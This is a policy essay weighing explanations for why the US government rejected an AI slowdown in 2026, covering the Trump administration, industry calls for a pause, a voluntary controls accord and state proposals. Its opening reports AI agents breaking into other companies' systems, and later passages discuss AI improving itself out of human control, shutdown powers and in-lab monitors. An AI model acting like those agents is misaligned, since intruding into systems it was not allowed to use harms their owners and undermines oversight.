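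That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to coordinate a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within two days President Trump repeated to reporters in Ireland that whoever wins at AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. He later said that the United States would not slow down.

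The heads of the leading American laboratories were closer to agreement than ever before, but this had no visible effect on President Trump. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. It was reasonable to suspect self-interest, but that was a reason to examine what the executives wanted. The suspicion would also have been more plausible if they had asked for limits only on their competitors.

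Later that month Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not require anyone to stop training. White House officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By the end of the year each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording closely fits the summer's attacks, so the incident did produce a response, though a far milder one than a halt.

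Those who think governments are waiting for an accident can reply that the attacks were not bad enough. Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before "major incidents", which may be right. The weakness of this reply is that people could give it after almost any incident and say that the next one will be bad enough.

The idea that governments simply do what AI companies want fits the evidence less well. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of models that had become too powerful to contain easily, The Business Times reported. He also wanted developers barred for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train new ones, to guard against AI improving itself out of human control. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The government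 had refused a pause when companies opposed one, and the president still refused when two of the most important companies asked for something close to it. A more careful version of the idea still fits, because the accord left the companies to police themselves, and others with a large stake in AI, including chipmakers and investors, had not asked for a halt.

Amodei's request also slightly strengthens the legal explanation, since he would hardly need to ask Congress for a power that the government clearly had. But Trump held back because he did not want to use such a power, rather than because he lacked it.

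Anthropic's delay is evidence on whether a short pause was practical. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

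Anthropic was using the time much as Jason Matheny had suggested in 2023, when others asked what a six-month pause would be for. The example is limited because smaller experiments continued, Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and nobody outside the company was responsible for checking it. He did want to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. That idea has a precedent in the United States, which, as Scher points out, has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

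The evidence from 2026 supports the rivalry explanation better than most of the others, but in a different form. Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China, so the fear of losing still mattered a great deal. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts the president's wish to leave AI alone even with Xi Jinping's position. Xi had not offered to halt anything, but whereas Rounds had wanted to know in 2023 whether China would stop too, Trump did not make his answer depend on it.

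California fits the rivalry explanation less well. The state is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and has more to lose from a halt than almost anywhere else. Yet *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act to cover the danger that AI might start to improve itself. These were only proposals, and an emergency shutdown power is not a general pause. Still, American officials and legislators put them forward even though fear of China was supposed to keep the country from considering such measures.

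That suggests a simpler explanation, that the answer depends heavily on who holds office. The Biden and Trump administrations faced the same rival and neither paused, so a change of president was not enough by itself to bring about a pause. But it did change how much each government was willing to require of the companies, and by December 2026 American politicians disagreed more openly about stopping AI than they had in 2023. The new Congress could test this explanation within months. If it passes a bill granting the power to halt that Amodei requested, Trump can veto the bill, and if he signs it, he will still have to decide whether to use the power.
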